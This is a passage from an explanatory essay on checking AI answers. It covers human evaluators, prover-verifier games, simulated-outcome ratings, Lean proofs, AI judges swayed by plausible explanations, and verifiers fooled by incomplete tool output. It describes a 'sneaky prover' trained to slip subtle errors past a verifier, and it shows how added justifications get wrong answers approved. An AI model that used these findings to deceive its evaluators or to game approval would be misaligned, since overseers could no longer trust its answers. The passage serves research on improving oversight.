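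Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer and were right 73% of the time, about the same as the 106 people in the main study. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main study, though two others did very badly. With so few people, this is only a hint that seeing the answer first holds good researchers back.

An evaluator's overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether these methods would improve training. If a model is right 75% of the time, an evaluator who accepts every answer is also right 75% of the time, but rewards the model equally for right and wrong answers. An evaluator who accepts 80% of the right answers and 45% of the wrong ones is right only 74% of the time, yet each percentage point the model gains in accuracy raises its approval rate by 0.35 points.

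For this reason, one result from the first study deserves more attention than the overall figures suggest. When the AI was wrong, people who had read arguments for both sides were more accurate than people who hadn't, and they didn't seem to do worse when it was right. Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, and the list of points in the second study didn't help in this way. Still, the result matches what Kenton and colleagues found with AI judges.

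### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Developers can also train the model itself to give answers that are easier to check, a property Kirchner and colleagues call legibility. They tested this approach on grade-school mathematics problems with known answers, where ordinary training can reward correctness directly.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) first used gold labels to train a model only to get the right final answer. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, and they made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking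 matters most.

The researchers' alternative is a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. In the main experiments, the verifier had used about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in its initial training. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples with known answers.
2. The prover learns to play two roles. As the helpful prover, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. As the sneaky prover, it earns reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.

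In the next round, the verifier also trains on the sneaky prover's wrong solutions, so the old tricks stop working and the sneaky prover has to find new ones. Over several rounds, the verifier gets harder to fool, and the helpful prover learns a style in which right and wrong solutions are easy to tell apart.

To calculate the reward, the researchers take a batch of solutions to one problem and subtract the average verifier score from each solution's score. Call the result V′. If V′ is zero or below, the reward is −1. If it is above zero, then

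reward = V′ if the solution fits the prover's role, and −V′ if it doesn't

When a wrong solution scores above average, the helpful prover's penalty therefore increases with how convincing the solution is. Training on approval alone instead rewards errors more the more convincing they are.

As the rounds went on, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's and were correct much more often. But OpenAI reports that it gained only half as much accuracy as the model trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the helpful prover's accuracy at 60% and the other model's at 80%.

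The game can fail if the verifier is the wrong size. With a verifier ten times smaller than the main one, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't become harder to fool over the rounds, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard for others to check. The researchers suspect that a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier that closely resembles it.

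The game also produces a model skilled at deception. The sneaky prover's early solutions contained obvious mistakes, but its later ones had a single small slip, such as turning a sentence into the wrong equation. Contractors caught fewer of these errors as training went on, though this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Developers could use such a model to make practice material for critics, in place of the bugs contractors planted for CriticGPT.

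This method depends on having an answer key during training. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained this way would also write clearly about problems without known answers, but they used only one set of problems and didn't test this. They also gave people only 45 seconds to judge each solution, and someone with ten minutes might have been able to judge the messier ones.

The loss of accuracy may be avoidable. Kim and Lee let one model solve problems in its own way and trained a second, the translator, to rewrite its solutions in a form that a small verifier could check. The translator has to keep the solver's answer even if it is wrong, but training penalises it for making a wrong answer convincing. The solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 22.3% for a model trained with their version of the original game. The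 models were small, and nobody tested whether people found the translated solutions easier to check.

### Ratings after a simulated outcome

Even when an assistant's answer is easy to follow, a customer may not be able to judge it until the purchase arrives. In Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, people regretted fewer purchases when the assistant had learned from ratings given after a simulated outcome. The method makes truth easier to approve of because raters see the result of a false promise before they rate it.

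Rating answers by their simulated outcomes helps only if the simulation is accurate. The invented raters accepted 90% of model B's right answers and 70% of its wrong ones, so each extra percentage point of accuracy raised approval by 0.2 points. If they instead rate answers by simulated outcomes, and the simulation is right 80% of the time for both kinds, they accept 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Each point of accuracy then raises approval by 0.6 points. But if the simulator makes the same mistakes as the adviser, it may show a good outcome for 60% of the wrong answers. If the raters still accept 80% of the right ones, the increase is 0.2 points, the same as without the simulation.

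A simulator with access to a television's specifications will rarely be wrong about whether the television has 8K resolution. Simulating the result of a medical treatment or a business plan is much harder, and the simulator may repeat the same popular misconceptions as the adviser. Rewarding outcomes can also bring back the longer schemes that Farquhar and colleagues were trying to prevent.

Other proposals keep the ratings but correct for known errors, for example by penalising agreement with false beliefs or by modelling what the evaluator could see. Automatic checks replace the rater wherever a program can establish the answer.

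### Tests and proof checkers

Automatic tests can miss errors on inputs they don't cover. More thorough tests would have caught many of the wrong programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment, but a finite set can't cover every input a program might receive.

A proof checker leaves less room for error. Lean, the best-known example, is a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a program can check every step. Confident prose doesn't affect the result, and a step that merely looks right fails. The program would catch an invalid step even in an obfuscated argument of 100 steps.

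OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026) shows how far such checking currently reaches. The company released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*.

For those results, readers must again judge whether an argument looks right, and very few people can do that for research mathematics. If 200 of the manuscripts had no formal proof and each took a week to check, checking them all would take one specialist nearly four years. Other AI systems could help translate the remaining proofs into Lean, but a failed translation doesn't show that the original proof was wrong.

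Lean can confirm that a complete proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check that this statement means the same as the claim in the manuscript, because a small change in a definition can turn a hard theorem into an easy one. People also have to judge whether the result is new or worth having. Outside mathematics and some kinds of software, there is usually no formal statement to check an answer against. For example, nobody has formally specified what makes a good answer to a question about a family quarrel.

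### AI judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers often use another language model to judge answers that no program can check. An AI judge doesn't get tired or skip the reading, and it may have more relevant knowledge than a contractor. But it can also favour wrong answers that sound right.

Cai, Wang and colleagues tested this in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (October 2026), using questions about medical images, charts and photographs. They showed 14 AI judges the image, the question and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. They then showed the judges the same answer with an explanation. The main test used 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones, and the table gives the average share that the judges accepted.

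| What came with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.6% | 76.7% |
| An ordinary justification | 70.3% | 87.4% |
| The reasoning that had produced the answer | 71.4% | 88.3% |
| A deliberately persuasive argument | 70.1% | 87.4% |

Explanations made the judges more willing to accept any answer, without clearly changing how well they could tell right from wrong. In the experiments described earlier, longer explanations had a similar effect on people's confidence. By these averages, a point of accuracy raises the judges' approval by only about 0.19 points without explanations and 0.17 with them. Adding an explanation to a wrong answer raises its chance of acceptance by about 13 percentage points. A model trained on such a judge's approval could therefore gain more approval by learning to justify its answers than by correcting them.

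On average, the 41 persuasion techniques tested were no more effective than an ordinary justification, though some did slightly better. Filtering out manipulative language would therefore not solve the problem. The content of the explanation did matter, since a vague one with no details about the question made judges slightly more suspicious, and one taken from a different question made them much more suspicious. When given a plausible explanation, judges accepted 36–39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" without one.

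A developer could easily miss this because the judges' overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The judges also accepted more right answers, which made up for most of the extra wrong ones. Cai and colleagues also tried telling judges to be careful and having them solve the question first, but these gave limited protection that varied between models.

The judges could answer only about half of the questions correctly by themselves, so these figures don't apply to easy questions. Eight openly available models accepted about 20 percentage points more wrong answers when they saw explanations, and four of the six commercial models accepted 4–13 points more. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, although Luna was misled on a separate set of questions. Better judges may therefore not be misled by ordinary explanations,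 but a developer would need gold labels to find out which judges these are.

A judge that reasons well can still approve a false answer if it doesn't have the facts. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied a research assistant for a historical archive. One of its search tools found 4,772 documents for the year 1920 but retrieved only the first 20, and its output began "Found 20 document(s)". An assistant reading this could reasonably tell a user that there were 20 documents, and an AI verifier comparing that answer with the tool's output would see nothing wrong.

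Jeffries wrote 30 false answers based on three kinds of incomplete output and gave each answer to three AI verifiers. The verifiers accepted the false answers in all 90 judgments, but rejected them in all 90 when the output stated the missing limits or uncertainty. Clearer output helped less with a fourth kind of error, confusing two sets of identification numbers. The three verifiers judged ten of these false answers each and accepted them 14 times out of 30 with the clearer output, compared with 18 without it.

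The wording of the question mattered too. In another test, Jeffries had two verifiers judge each of 46 false answers that AI assistants had written from incomplete output. While the facts were missing, asking whether an answer was correct, instead of whether the output supported it, made no difference, and the verifiers accepted the false answers in 90 of 92 judgements. When they were given the missing facts but asked the original question, they accepted them in 56. They rejected the answers in all 92 only when they had the facts and were asked about correctness. The test covered one system and one researcher's selection of errors, but the same could happen with any judge, human or AI, that sees only a summary of what a tool did.
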